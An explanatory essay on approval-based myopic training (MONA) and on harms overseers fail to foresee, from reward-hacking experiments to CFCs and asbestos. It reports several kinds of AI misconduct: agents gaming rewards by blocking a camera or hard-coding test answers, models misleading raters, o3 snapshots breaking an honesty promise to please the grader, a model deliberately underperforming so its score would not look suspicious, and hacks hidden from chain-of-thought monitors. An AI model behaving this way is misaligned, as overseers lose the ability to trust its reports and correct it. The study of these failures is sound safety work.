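*Camera Dropbox* is a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in its bottom left corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera at the end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues after the first box falls in, and the agent can then push in the other box for a second reward.

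This environment is small enough that the researchers could calculate the agent's best choices exactly instead of training a neural network, and could set the horizon anywhere from one step to the whole episode of up to 50 steps. They took approval from a policy that was optimal for the intended task, which gives a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for each additional one. With this perfect approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera.

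Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the one-step agent did the intended task less consistently and needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with large errors, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't hack. They conclude that approval can be quite inaccurate and still work. But a developer looking for that horizon has to recognize hacking, which the researchers could do because they had designed the hack.

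Another experiment removed approval altogether. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent trained with very noisy approval. The errors in that approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a box. The agent probably hacked more with noisy approval because it picks the action with the highest rating, and when errors are that large, the overseer has often badly overrated that action. Under MONA, an overseer who gives no ratings may therefore be safer than one who gives confident ratings that are often wrong.

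In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the trick required more boxes, the agent found it only at longer horizons. Developers who knew how complicated the simplest trick was could use this to choose a horizon, but as the researchers point out, in practice they won't know and will have to guess conservatively.

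### Starting with an agent that already hacks

MONA might prevent hacking by keeping the agent from ever trying a hack, or by not rewarding the hack when the agent does try it. Only the second would help with an agent that already knows the hack.

To separate them, Farquhar and colleagues switched to a neural network trained with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. They trained it from scratch ten times with each method. Ordinary RL again learned to block the camera, and MONA learned the intended behavior. They then started MONA from a policy that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box in about as many training steps as an agent that started from scratch. Three runs of this test gave similar results.

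So MONA does more than steer the agent's early attempts. But the approval in this test was perfect. It came from a policy that solved the task as intended, so blocking the camera scored lower than going straight for the hole. An overseer who saw nothing wrong with blocking the camera and rated both equally would have given the agent no reason to stop. The test shows that MONA can remove a bad habit that the overseer marks down. The test-writing and loan experiments, in which the overseer missed the problem, both started with a model that hadn't yet learned the trick.

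### A follow-up with a learned overseer

Heath returned to Camera Dropbox in March 2026. He began with the DeepMind team's released results for its PPO experiment rather than repeating the training. In those results, ordinary RL has a hacking rate of 91.5% and an intended-behavior rate of 7.7%, while MONA's rates are 0% and 99.9%.

In his own best run with a learned overseer, the agent also never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes.

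The absence of hacking shows little about whether learned approval is safe. To hack, the agent had to block the camera and then push in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, and it could seldom push in one. It had also trained only briefly, and an ordinary RL agent might not have learned to hack in that time either. Heath compares his result with ordinary RL agents that trained hundreds of times as long. A fair test of the learned overseer would train both agents for the same amount of time, long enough for the ordinary one to start hacking.

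Heath adds that his overseer's ratings may have been too poor to teach the agent anything, good or bad. He also ran most of his configurations only once. Longer training might have produced a competent and honest agent, or one that had discovered how to hack.

One of the learned overseer's two models was built to predict the hack, so a long training run would test only whether imperfect ratings can keep an agent away from a known hack. A different experiment would be needed to find out what happens when the overseer's data contain no example of the harm.

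### What the experiments don't measure

All the harms in these experiments occur within the episode, and the designers knew about them in advance. They needed to know in order to measure hacking, which they did by running reliable tests, changing nationalities and counting boxes. In two of the three environments, they kept this knowledge from the overseer, which is a reasonable way to imitate a harm that the overseer misses. But the experiments can't show how often approval-trained agents cause harms that the designers also missed, or harms that appear years later.

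The experiments also favor MONA because, in each environment, the reward for results pushes the agent toward the harm. Easy tests, hidden nationalities, and a blocked camera all raise the score. None of the environments contains a harm like the failed bolt inspection, which results would teach an agent to avoid. A fair comparison would need both kinds of harm, because MONA removes both the incentive to pursue harmful outcomes that look good and the chance to learn from bad ones.

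Ordinary RL doesn't always find the trick, either. Farquhar and colleagues built another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny, and MONA to teach them to compete. During training the agents did try to collude, for instance by hinting that they wouldn't bid aggressively in a round, or by using the size of an opening bid as a signal. But under both methods they settled on bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect their training setup was the cause and left the environment out of their main results. They also found that in early versions of the test-writing task, both methods produced safe agents because the model rarely tried the trick. The published experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent multi-step hacking where ordinary RL causes it, but not how often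 this happens.

### When the harmful path looks best at every step

The theorem rules out an incentive, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee good behavior, even with perfect optimization. An agent can still follow a harmful path if each step happens to be the most attractive one available.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks for access to the delivery records so that it can answer suppliers faster, and the head of purchasing approves because this is useful. Four steps later a delivery is late, and the agent can now edit the record to mark it as on time. Training never rewarded the agent for getting access in order to falsify records, but the agent can now falsify one in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is highly unlikely to come across long, harmful strategies this way without planning, because strategies that look good and turn out badly are hard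 to find. Their claim is more plausible for elaborate tricks than for short ones like this, where each step has an ordinary business reason.

This possibility is also why they can't prove that a short horizon rules out a particular class of reward hacks. They would like to say that a longer horizon always leads to a higher total reward and more danger, so that developers could turn a single dial. Their counterexample is an agent that makes one choice, up or down, and then receives three rewards in a row. With a horizon of one step it goes up and collects 91 in total. With a horizon of two steps it goes down and collects −91. The following rewards produce this pattern:

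| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total after one | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and goes up. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and goes down, missing the loss of 100 that comes next. An agent that sees all three rewards goes up again. The one-step agent chose the better path only by luck, and with other numbers it could have chosen the worse one. A developer who lengthens the horizon to catch one delayed harm may move the agent onto a path with a worse harm just beyond the new horizon.

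### Far-sighted agents from short-sighted training

So far, "accident" has meant a harm that training gave the agent no reason to cause. But the agent might have its own reasons to cause one. Training with a one-step horizon doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead, and an agent that plans further could deliberately use whatever the overseer misses.

Ngo's version of this objection begins with a piece of algebra. Take any set of approval ratings, and define a reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by

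$$R(s,a,s')=r^{A}(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}r^{A}(s',a')$$

Suppose the head of purchasing rates choosing the cheap supplier 7 and would rate the best action available at the next step 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward $R$ for choosing the supplier is 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. An ordinary RL agent adds the discounted value of what comes next, 4.5, and gets 7 again. The far-sighted agent trained on $R$ and the short-sighted agent trained on approval value every action identically, so the same behavior is best for both.

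Ngo concludes that the same kind of thinking will do well under both methods. If the ratings reflect long-term consequences, an agent can predict them by working out those consequences, which means planning. He also doubts that agents would stumble into the most serious harms. For example, an agent is very unlikely to rewrite its own training code through random trial and error if the developers take basic precautions. If it does rewrite the code, it will probably be because it understood what it was doing and wanted to. Developers therefore need to prevent that intention from forming, and Ngo sees little reason to think that short-sighted training would prevent it.

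Shah agreed that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted mind, and he didn't count short-sightedness among the training's main benefits. He argued instead that people's mistakes do less damage when they rate actions than when they reward results. A small error in a reward for results can make a catastrophe the best strategy, because money, influence and control help with almost any goal. A small error in approval is unlikely to do so, because the agent gains from seizing control only if the overseer approves of the steps that lead to it. A developer who already has good ratings also has no reason to convert them algebraically into rewards and make the agent work out the ratings again.

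Ngo replied that an overseer who wants results will have to approve of whatever produces them. If she rates actions by how many berries they will help the agent collect, she will approve of actions that give it more power to collect berries. Shah answered that she would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. The exchange ended with Ngo's reply that someone giving rewards could also penalize this if she noticed it.

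The MONA experiments support Shah on one point. Ngo's equivalence holds only if a developer converts the ratings into a special reward. When Farquhar and colleagues used the same unconverted ratings with both methods, agents trained with ordinary RL learned the tricks and agents trained with MONA didn't. But the experiments don't test whether short-sighted training produces agents with long-term goals, which is the part of Ngo's objection that Shah accepted.

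In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains how such goals could arise and distinguishes two dangers. In the first, an AI system grabs a little power without anyone noticing, does better at its task because of it, and learns to grab power more and more boldly. Byrnes agrees that short-sighted training solves this problem, because it never rewards what the system gained in the outside world. In the second, the system behaves perfectly throughout training and then turns on its developers when it has the chance. He thinks short-sighted training does little to prevent this.

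Byrnes's argument is about systems that think for a long time, perhaps hours, before each step. Planning, inventing strategies, noticing what it doesn't know and predicting the overseer's judgment all help such a system produce proposals that the overseer will like. Predicting the future helps too, because the overseer's ratings depend partly on what she expects to happen, which is somewhat related to what actually happens. Proposals that the system expects to lead to good outcomes therefore tend to get high ratings. He expects the system to come to want those outcomes at least partly for their own sake.

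As Byrnes concedes, training would correct this if the system ever gave up approval now for a result it wanted later. But as long as wanting good long-term results also earns high ratings, training strengthens that desire. Pursuing long-term goals may conflict with earning approval only in an unfamiliar situation, where a capable system could succeed on its first try, before training could correct it.

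Byrnes bases this on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat like human brains do, and he says readers who expect otherwise may reasonably disagree. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal Byrnes was assessing, thinks an AI system trained this way is noticeably less likely to develop dangerous goals by itself than a system trained on results is to learn them from its rewards. Byrnes allows that training on results may be worse in this respect too.

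If Byrnes is right, the overseer's blind spots become more dangerous. When she rates two suppliers equally, an agent without goals of its own chooses by habit or at random. An agent that wanted wider access to the company's network could choose the supplier whose ordering system required that access. The choice would not lower the agent's approval, so training would not discourage it from choosing the same way again.

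## How single-step training finds the overseer's mistakes

Even an agent with no goals of its own can learn to take actions whose flaws the overseer misses. An action can get a high rating either because it is good or because the overseer missed something bad about it. The more actions training tries, the more likely it is that the top-rated one ranks first partly because of the overseer's mistake.

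MONA can't prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call *single-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired action gets a high reward by itself. Sycophancy is one example. Another occurs in their programming environment, where the agent can write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Some agents did this, although a penalty on long code meant this wasn't the best strategy.

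### Overrating the winner

Suppose *n* suppliers make equally good offers, each worth $q$, and the head of purchasing misjudges each one by a random amount. Her errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. She is right about offers on average, but not about the one she rates highest. Since the offers are equally good, the winner is simply the offer she overrates most:

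$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k r^{A}_k\right]-q=m_n\,\sigma$$

Here $r^{A}_k$ is her rating of offer *k*, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The results below assume her errors have a standard deviation of $500.

| Offers compared | $m_n$ | How much she overrates the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | $420 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $770 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $1,250 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $1,620 |

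If she did the purchasing herself, she might compare three quotes. If an agent searches through a thousand, she overrates the winner by almost four times as much, even though her judgment of any single quote is no worse. This error grows slowly with the number of quotes, and even a million would bring $m_n$ to only about 4.9.

RL tries many variations and moves toward those that score well, though it doesn't rank a list of a thousand offers. It also averages over many ratings. If the overseer is generous on Monday and strict on Tuesday, the two errors tend to cancel out. But if she never thinks about coatings, she makes the same error every day, and the model can learn to exploit it. A reward model trained to imitate her ratings will have persistent errors too, some copied from her and some its own.

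### When selection does little damage

Real offers differ in quality, and selection also favors the good ones. Suppose their true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, independently of her errors. Compared with an average offer, the winner's real advantage and the amount by which she overrates it are then

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{m_n\,\tau^{2}}{\sqrt{\tau^{2}+\sigma^{2}}}\qquad\text{overrating}=\frac{m_n\,\sigma^{2}}{\sqrt{\tau^{2}+\sigma^{2}}}$$

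With 100 offers, this gives:

| Spread of real values ($\tau$) | Spread of errors ($\sigma$) | Real advantage of the winner | Overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

When the overseer's errors are small compared with the real differences between options, her choice is excellent but slightly worse than she expected. Even in the last row, the winner is better than average, so she still gains from choosing by her ratings. In this model, selection makes her too optimistic about the winner but doesn't steer her toward harm.

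That changes when the overlooked harm makes the action attractive. Suppose 5 of 100 suppliers save money by making the zinc coating too thin. If they keep the savings and charge the same as everyone else, the cheapest quote comes from one of them 5% of the time. Now suppose they pass the savings on, so their quotes average 10% less than the other suppliers' quotes. If both groups' quotes vary with a standard deviation of 5% of the other suppliers' average price, the cheapest of the 100 comes from a thin-coating supplier about 80% of the time.

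An overseer who rewards low prices and knows nothing about coatings would train the agent to buy bad bolts on most orders, even though only one supplier in twenty sells them. Many other harms could arise the same way, because skipping a safety check saves time and leaving out a warning makes a product easier to sell.

Less selection would help. Farquhar and colleagues discuss *quantilization*, in which an agent aims to do fairly well instead of as well as possible. If the purchasing agent picked at random among the ten cheapest quotes, it would choose a thin-coating supplier about 35% of the time instead of 80%, but it would also pay more. They point out that the cutoff is hard to set. The more common remedies are to stop training early or keep the agent close to its starting behavior, but how close to keep it is also hard to judge when the overseer can't detect the hacking.

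### What the agent contributes to the mistake

So far the agent has not misled the overseer. It passed on accurate quotes, and neither of them knew about the coating, so her mistakes are *innocent overrating*. Better knowledge of bolts would fix them, but making the agent more honest would not.

The agent may also write a memo arguing for its choice. If memos that call a supplier "trusted by leading manufacturers" get higher ratings, training will produce more of them, regardless of the quality of the bolts. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent argue for its action can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An explanation can give the overseer information she needs, but it is also more text that training can adjust to raise the rating.

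Such *persuasive presentation* requires no intention to mislead. An agent might happen to describe delivery times in a way that reassures the overseer, and training would reinforce this because she rated it highly. Since the training process finds the weakness in her judgment, someone checking the agent's reasoning for a plan to mislead her might find nothing.

In *deliberate deception*, the agent knows about the thin coating and leaves it out so that the overseer will approve the order. This is more worrying as a sign of what the agent might do elsewhere. But it also means that the agent has the missing fact, unlike in innocent overrating, so an overseer with the right tools might be able to extract it.

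### Answers that convince hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied persuasion by training language models with RL from human feedback to answer questions about long passages and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' outputs, and compared these judgments with the known correct answers.

Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programming tasks. On the questions, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors that people usually check for. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, and a technique that could detect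 models deliberately trained to mislead didn't work on them.

This is close to the situation under MONA because each answer is a single step. The raters were in a hurry, though, and an overseer who spends a week on a rating should be harder to fool. The study also used models from 2024, and there is newer evidence on what models learn about their raters.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can come to act on its beliefs about whoever or whatever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Prompting the model to choose between what the grader rewards and what the developers want doesn't work well, since the model may recognize the test and give the answer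 it thinks the testers want.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed the models' beliefs instead. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the users preferred single ones, and the other version reversed these preferences. If the copy trained on the first version uses double quotation marks more often than the other copy, the model is following the grader over the users. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. In short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

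They then used it on snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had not yet received safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more than earlier ones did. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the snapshots' preferences changed comparatively little.

In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

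| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An overseer who tested it only when it held that belief would have badly misjudged how it behaves otherwise.

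Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared an openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

They also cite a case of deception from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

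None of this is direct evidence about approval-based training. OpenAI did not train o3 on an overseer's forecasts, and a different reward might teach reward-seeking more slowly. But short-sighted optimization doesn't remove the incentive to seek reward, since a MONA agent still gains from influencing its current rating. And an agent that has learned to predict what its overseer notices could exploit what she overlooks without first finding it by trial and error in training.

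### Shortcuts that disappear from view

An overseer might try to catch such an agent by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This works only as long as the reasoning remains informative, and a penalty during training can interfere with that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

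Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who judged progress by the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty in the first run probably caused the silence. The first run was small and didn't contribute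 to any released model, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

The model need not have hidden the shortcut deliberately. If two solutions take the same shortcut and only one mentions it in its reasoning, that one is penalized more. Repeating this often enough is enough to train a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but developers can do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning to learn about harms she can't foresee herself should therefore keep that reasoning from affecting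 her ratings. This is awkward under approval-based training because the agent's explanation may be part of what she rates.

### Why single-step mistakes may be tolerable

Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA replaces this problem with an easier one rather than solving it, because single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous than multi-step hacks. With a single action, the agent has fewer ways to undermine its own evaluation, and it can't first lead the overseer into a situation that no human has seen before. Developers also choose how large a step is, so they can limit how much one step can do.

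They call the claim about detection a pragmatic argument, which holds only if developers make steps small enough to evaluate accurately. This seems right for their example, since anyone who reads a program that returns a stored answer for each test can see what is wrong with it.

According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Karnofsky defends single-step training while accepting that it teaches an AI system to propose steps that look better than they are. He doesn't think this inclination leads to the system escaping human control, and Byrnes agrees. Byrnes expects the system's explanations to grow more elaborate and gradually turn into subtle manipulation, and even into disinformation where the overseer can't check the facts. But he considers learning to get a high score for a proposal in this way much less bad than learning to manipulate people into helping the system escape.

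This argument is fairly convincing about loss of control. An agent can learn to oversell bolts without being rewarded for acquiring power. Byrnes worries that skill at manipulating raters could generalize to other kinds of manipulation, and the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b is some evidence that such habits spread. Still, such generalization is a weaker pressure than rewarding the agent for whatever it gains by manipulating people.

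### When the mistake takes years to appear

The claim about detection is much weaker for delayed harms. The evidence that a program uses stored answers is in the program itself, but an order for bolts that will corrode in two years may look exactly like an order for good ones. Making the steps smaller doesn't help. If the agent compared quotes, chose a supplier and filled in the order form in separate steps, the whole harm would still come from the choice of supplier.

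Smaller steps can limit the damage from each mistake, but developers need to know how small the steps must be. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping a step safely below the size at which one action could have an unacceptably dangerous effect, and they acknowledge that this size is uncertain for highly capable systems. Estimating it also takes foresight, because a company can cap each order at $5,000 and still lose far more than that if the bolts go into machines it later has to recall.

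Delay also lets small mistakes accumulate. Suppose the agent orders from the bad supplier every week and gets high ratings for the low price, but each order eventually causes $20,000 in repairs. If the problem showed up within a week, the company could change its ratings after one or two orders. If it takes two years, the agent will have placed about 104 orders before the first complaint, and repairs for those orders will cost the company roughly $2.1 million.

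## Slow, diffuse and novel harms

The head of purchasing could have caught the corroding bolts by asking an engineer about zinc, but four kinds of harm are harder to catch. *Slow harm* appears long after the action that causes it. *Diffuse harm* falls on so many people, or comes from so many actions, that each share is too small to notice. *Novel harm* works through a mechanism the overseer doesn't know. *Harm from combination* comes from a sequence of actions that would each be acceptable alone.

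One harm can fit several of these descriptions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that thinned the ozone layer, took decades to do visible damage, escaped in small amounts from millions of products, and acted through chemistry that nobody had worked out when companies began selling them. Any overseer would have struggled to foresee this harm, since even the people who chose CFCs to make refrigeration safer did not.

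### A refrigerant that passed its tests

Refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley and Albert Henne, working for General Motors, looked for a replacement among compounds of carbon, fluorine and other elements. According to the magazine Invention & Technology, they tested each candidate's boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other properties. Dichlorodifluoromethane, later called Freon, boiled at a suitable temperature, did not burn and was not toxic. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it.

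The US Bureau of Mines also examined the gas. Sayers (1930), in *Toxicity Of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, noted that refrigerators and air conditioners would expose large numbers of people to the vapor of a new product and, for the first time, of an organic fluorine compound. The Bureau recognized that the gas was new, but it looked for the kinds of harm that earlier refrigerants had caused, poisoning and explosions. Other tests of the period exposed guinea pigs for up to two hours, about as long as a repairman or firefighter might breathe the gas.

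Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 where CFCs go after they leak. Stolarski describes the steps in *History of the study of atmospheric ozone*. CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe to breathe but also means that chemical reactions near the ground do not remove them. Rain does not remove them either, because they do not dissolve in water. They mix through the lower atmosphere and drift slowly up into the stratosphere. There they are exposed to ultraviolet light that the ozone layer mostly keeps from reaching the ground. The light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms, each of which destroys ozone in a cycle that leaves the chlorine free to start again.

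Even this theory underestimated the damage. It predicted a loss too small to detect by the mid-1980s, mostly at an altitude of about 40 kilometers. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of its stations had fallen 40% by the previous year. A Japanese scientist had recorded extremely low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1982, but according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, researchers recognized the full significance of his readings only after the British data appeared. Even researchers who already suspected CFCs were therefore surprised by the location and size of the damage.

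### What a careful overseer could have known in 1930

An overseer with the best scientific library of 1930 would have found parts of the explanation in it. The dates below come mostly from Stolarski's history.

| Link in the explanation | When scientists proposed or showed it |
|---|---|
| Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light | 1880 to 1918 |
| Chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone in light | 1907 |
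| A slow circulation carries air up into the stratosphere | 1949 |
| Small amounts of other gases control how much ozone there is | 1964 to 1971 |
| CFCs carry chlorine up to the ozone layer | 1974 |

The first two links were available, and the gas plainly contained chlorine. Yet people who knew both missed the connection decades later. In 1972 Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were studying whether chlorine from the space shuttle's exhaust could affect ozone. The chemist Don Stedman told them, "Chlorine destroys ozone. Everybody knows that!" When someone asked why they bothered with the shuttle, a negligible source, Stolarski replied that somebody might one day find a larger one, although CFCs were already widely used in spray cans and air conditioners.

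Suppose an overseer in 1930 had thought of the whole chain of events. She might have given a 10% chance that the gas would reach the stratosphere, a 10% chance that sunlight would break it up there, and a 10% chance that this would release enough chlorine to matter. If each estimate assumes that the previous step has happened, the chance of harm is 0.1%. That might well have been enough to withhold approval, because the larger a harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify blocking it, and this one would have damaged the whole planet's protection from ultraviolet light. A rough guess would have done, but nobody had thought of the chain.

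She could have noticed more general signs of danger. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on historical cases, treats CFCs before 1974 as a strong example of ignorance, because no one had even considered the possibility of an ozone hole. But it argues that people knew enough from the start to see three warning signs: the chemicals were artificial, they would persist, and they would spread everywhere. People could have deduced from these signs that any problem that developed would take many years to go away.

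This probably would not have changed the rating. The alternatives were known to poison people, and an overseer who rejected Freon over an unspecified worry would have been choosing sulfur dioxide. The same worry might have had more effect on the later decision to use CFCs in spray cans. A spray can releases all of its gas by design, while a refrigerator keeps its gas sealed in until something breaks, and hairspray is easier to give up than safe refrigeration. A careful overseer could have approved CFCs for refrigerators and refused them for spray cans without knowing anything about ozone.

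### Ignorance, error and inattention

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1936) asked why actions so often have unintended results. One cause is ignorance. The necessary knowledge may not exist, or the result may depend on too many circumstances to predict. Another is error, in which people misjudge the situation or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider the others. He also discussed values that require an action regardless of its consequences, and public predictions that change the behavior they predict.

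Training can't distinguish between these causes. A head of purchasing who has never heard of zinc corrosion, one who thinks this coating is thick enough, and one who is thinking only about this quarter's budget may all rate the order a 7, and the agent would receive the same update each time. But their employer would need to do something different in each case to improve the next rating.

In the formula for approval, the overseer adds up the futures she thinks might follow, each weighted by its probability. An error gives a future the wrong weight, but ignorance can be worse because it may leave the future out of the sum. The European Environment Agency makes a similar distinction. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they don't know some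 of the outcomes.

The agency also distinguishes *institutional ignorance*, where someone in society has the information but the decision-makers don't, from *societal ignorance*, where nobody has it. The thin coating was a case of institutional ignorance, because any corrosion engineer could have explained the danger. CFCs in 1930 were closer to societal ignorance, though partly institutional, since the chemists who knew about chlorine and ozone weren't the people choosing refrigerants.

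### Harm that arrives late

An overseer can still foresee a harm that is delayed. If she knows that thinly coated bolts corrode in two years, she can count the corrosion as easily as a failed inspection next week. Delay is a problem mainly because it keeps her from learning by experience, and long-range forecasts are generally harder to make well.

Asbestos shows that an overseer can miss a slow harm even when the evidence is available. Diseases caused by the dust often take decades to develop. According to the European Environment Agency, between 1898 and the 1920s there were clear warnings and recommendations to study death rates among workers, and methods for monitoring workers' health existed, but nobody monitored it systematically. The agency suspects that people assumed evidence of any harm would emerge by itself in time for them to act. In Merton's terms, this assumption is an error.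 An overseer makes the same error whenever she treats a lack of complaints about a product after two years as evidence about its effects after twenty.

She also can't rely on early symptoms, because some harms, such as those from CFCs, don't produce any. With benzene, asbestos and several other pollutants, obvious short-term effects did come before less obvious chronic ones, sometimes by many decades, so a short-term effect is a reason to look for further harm.

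The harm from DES, a synthetic estrogen, was both slow and novel. From the 1940s doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, by then in their teens and early twenties. It is hard to blame a doctor in 1950 for not predicting this. But a trial in Chicago had found by 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors who acted on that result would have stopped prescribing it 18 years before the link was found, without knowing that it caused cancer. An overseer who checks whether an action has a real benefit can likewise block one that has none, even without foreseeing its harm.

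A slow harm can also get past an overseer who sees it coming but gives it little weight. In the earlier example, action X gained 4 more than action Y and had a 5% chance of a harm of 1,000, and the overseer blocked it if she put that chance above 0.4%. Now suppose the harm comes 50 years later and she discounts the future by 5% a year. The harm counts as

$$\frac{1000}{1.05^{50}}\approx 87$$

and she blocks X only if she puts the chance above 4.6%. Her estimate now has to be almost exactly right. At 7% a year the threshold is about 12%, so she approves X even with a perfect forecast. More foresight doesn't help with that, because her ratings already reflect what she values.

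Organizations have a similar tendency, even without an explicit discount rate. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which contains the twelve lessons, observes that prevention usually has definite costs, which often come soon and fall on identifiable people. For example, the head of purchasing pays for better bolts out of her own budget this year. According to the report, the costs of inaction are vaguer and tend to come later, and it is harder to say who will bear them.

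### A loss too small for anyone to notice

Suppose an agent's action benefits its company by 5 units and harms each of a million people by 0.00001 units. The total harm is 10 units, twice the benefit. An overseer who treats imperceptible effects as zero counts only the benefit and approves the action every time.

| Times the agent acts | Total gain | Total harm | Loss to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
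| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

By the last row, people will probably notice that they are worse off, but no single action made a noticeable difference. An investigator who examined the actions one at a time would clear them all. The harm from CFCs was similar. A household refrigerator held a few hundred grams of gas, and the world made around a million tonnes a year at the peak, so a leaking refrigerator released less than a billionth of that.

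The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that ignoring imperceptible effects is a mistake. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. Parfit then supposed that each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse, so if imperceptible effects don't count, none of them has done anything wrong.

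The arithmetic shows what is odd about that conclusion. Let $H(k)$ measure how bad one victim's pain is after $k$ turns. Then

$$H(1000)-H(0)=\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\left[H(k)-H(k-1)\right]$$

If each turn made no difference at all, the turns would add up to nothing and the victim wouldn't be in pain. Since the victim is in agony, at least some turns must make things worse, whether or not anyone can feel the change. A critic can answer that pain doesn't fit on a single precise scale, so adding up the turns is meaningless. Parfit believed that pain can get worse imperceptibly, but for people who reject this, he also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm, if the person doing it knows that enough others are acting the same way.

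That second argument is especially strong for an overseer. When she approves an action, training makes the agent likely to act the same way again, and a company may run many copies of the agent, so she is in effect rating the whole column of the table at once. If she asks what happens when the agent does this 100,000 times, the loss to each person is 1, and she no longer has to decide whether 0.00001 matters.

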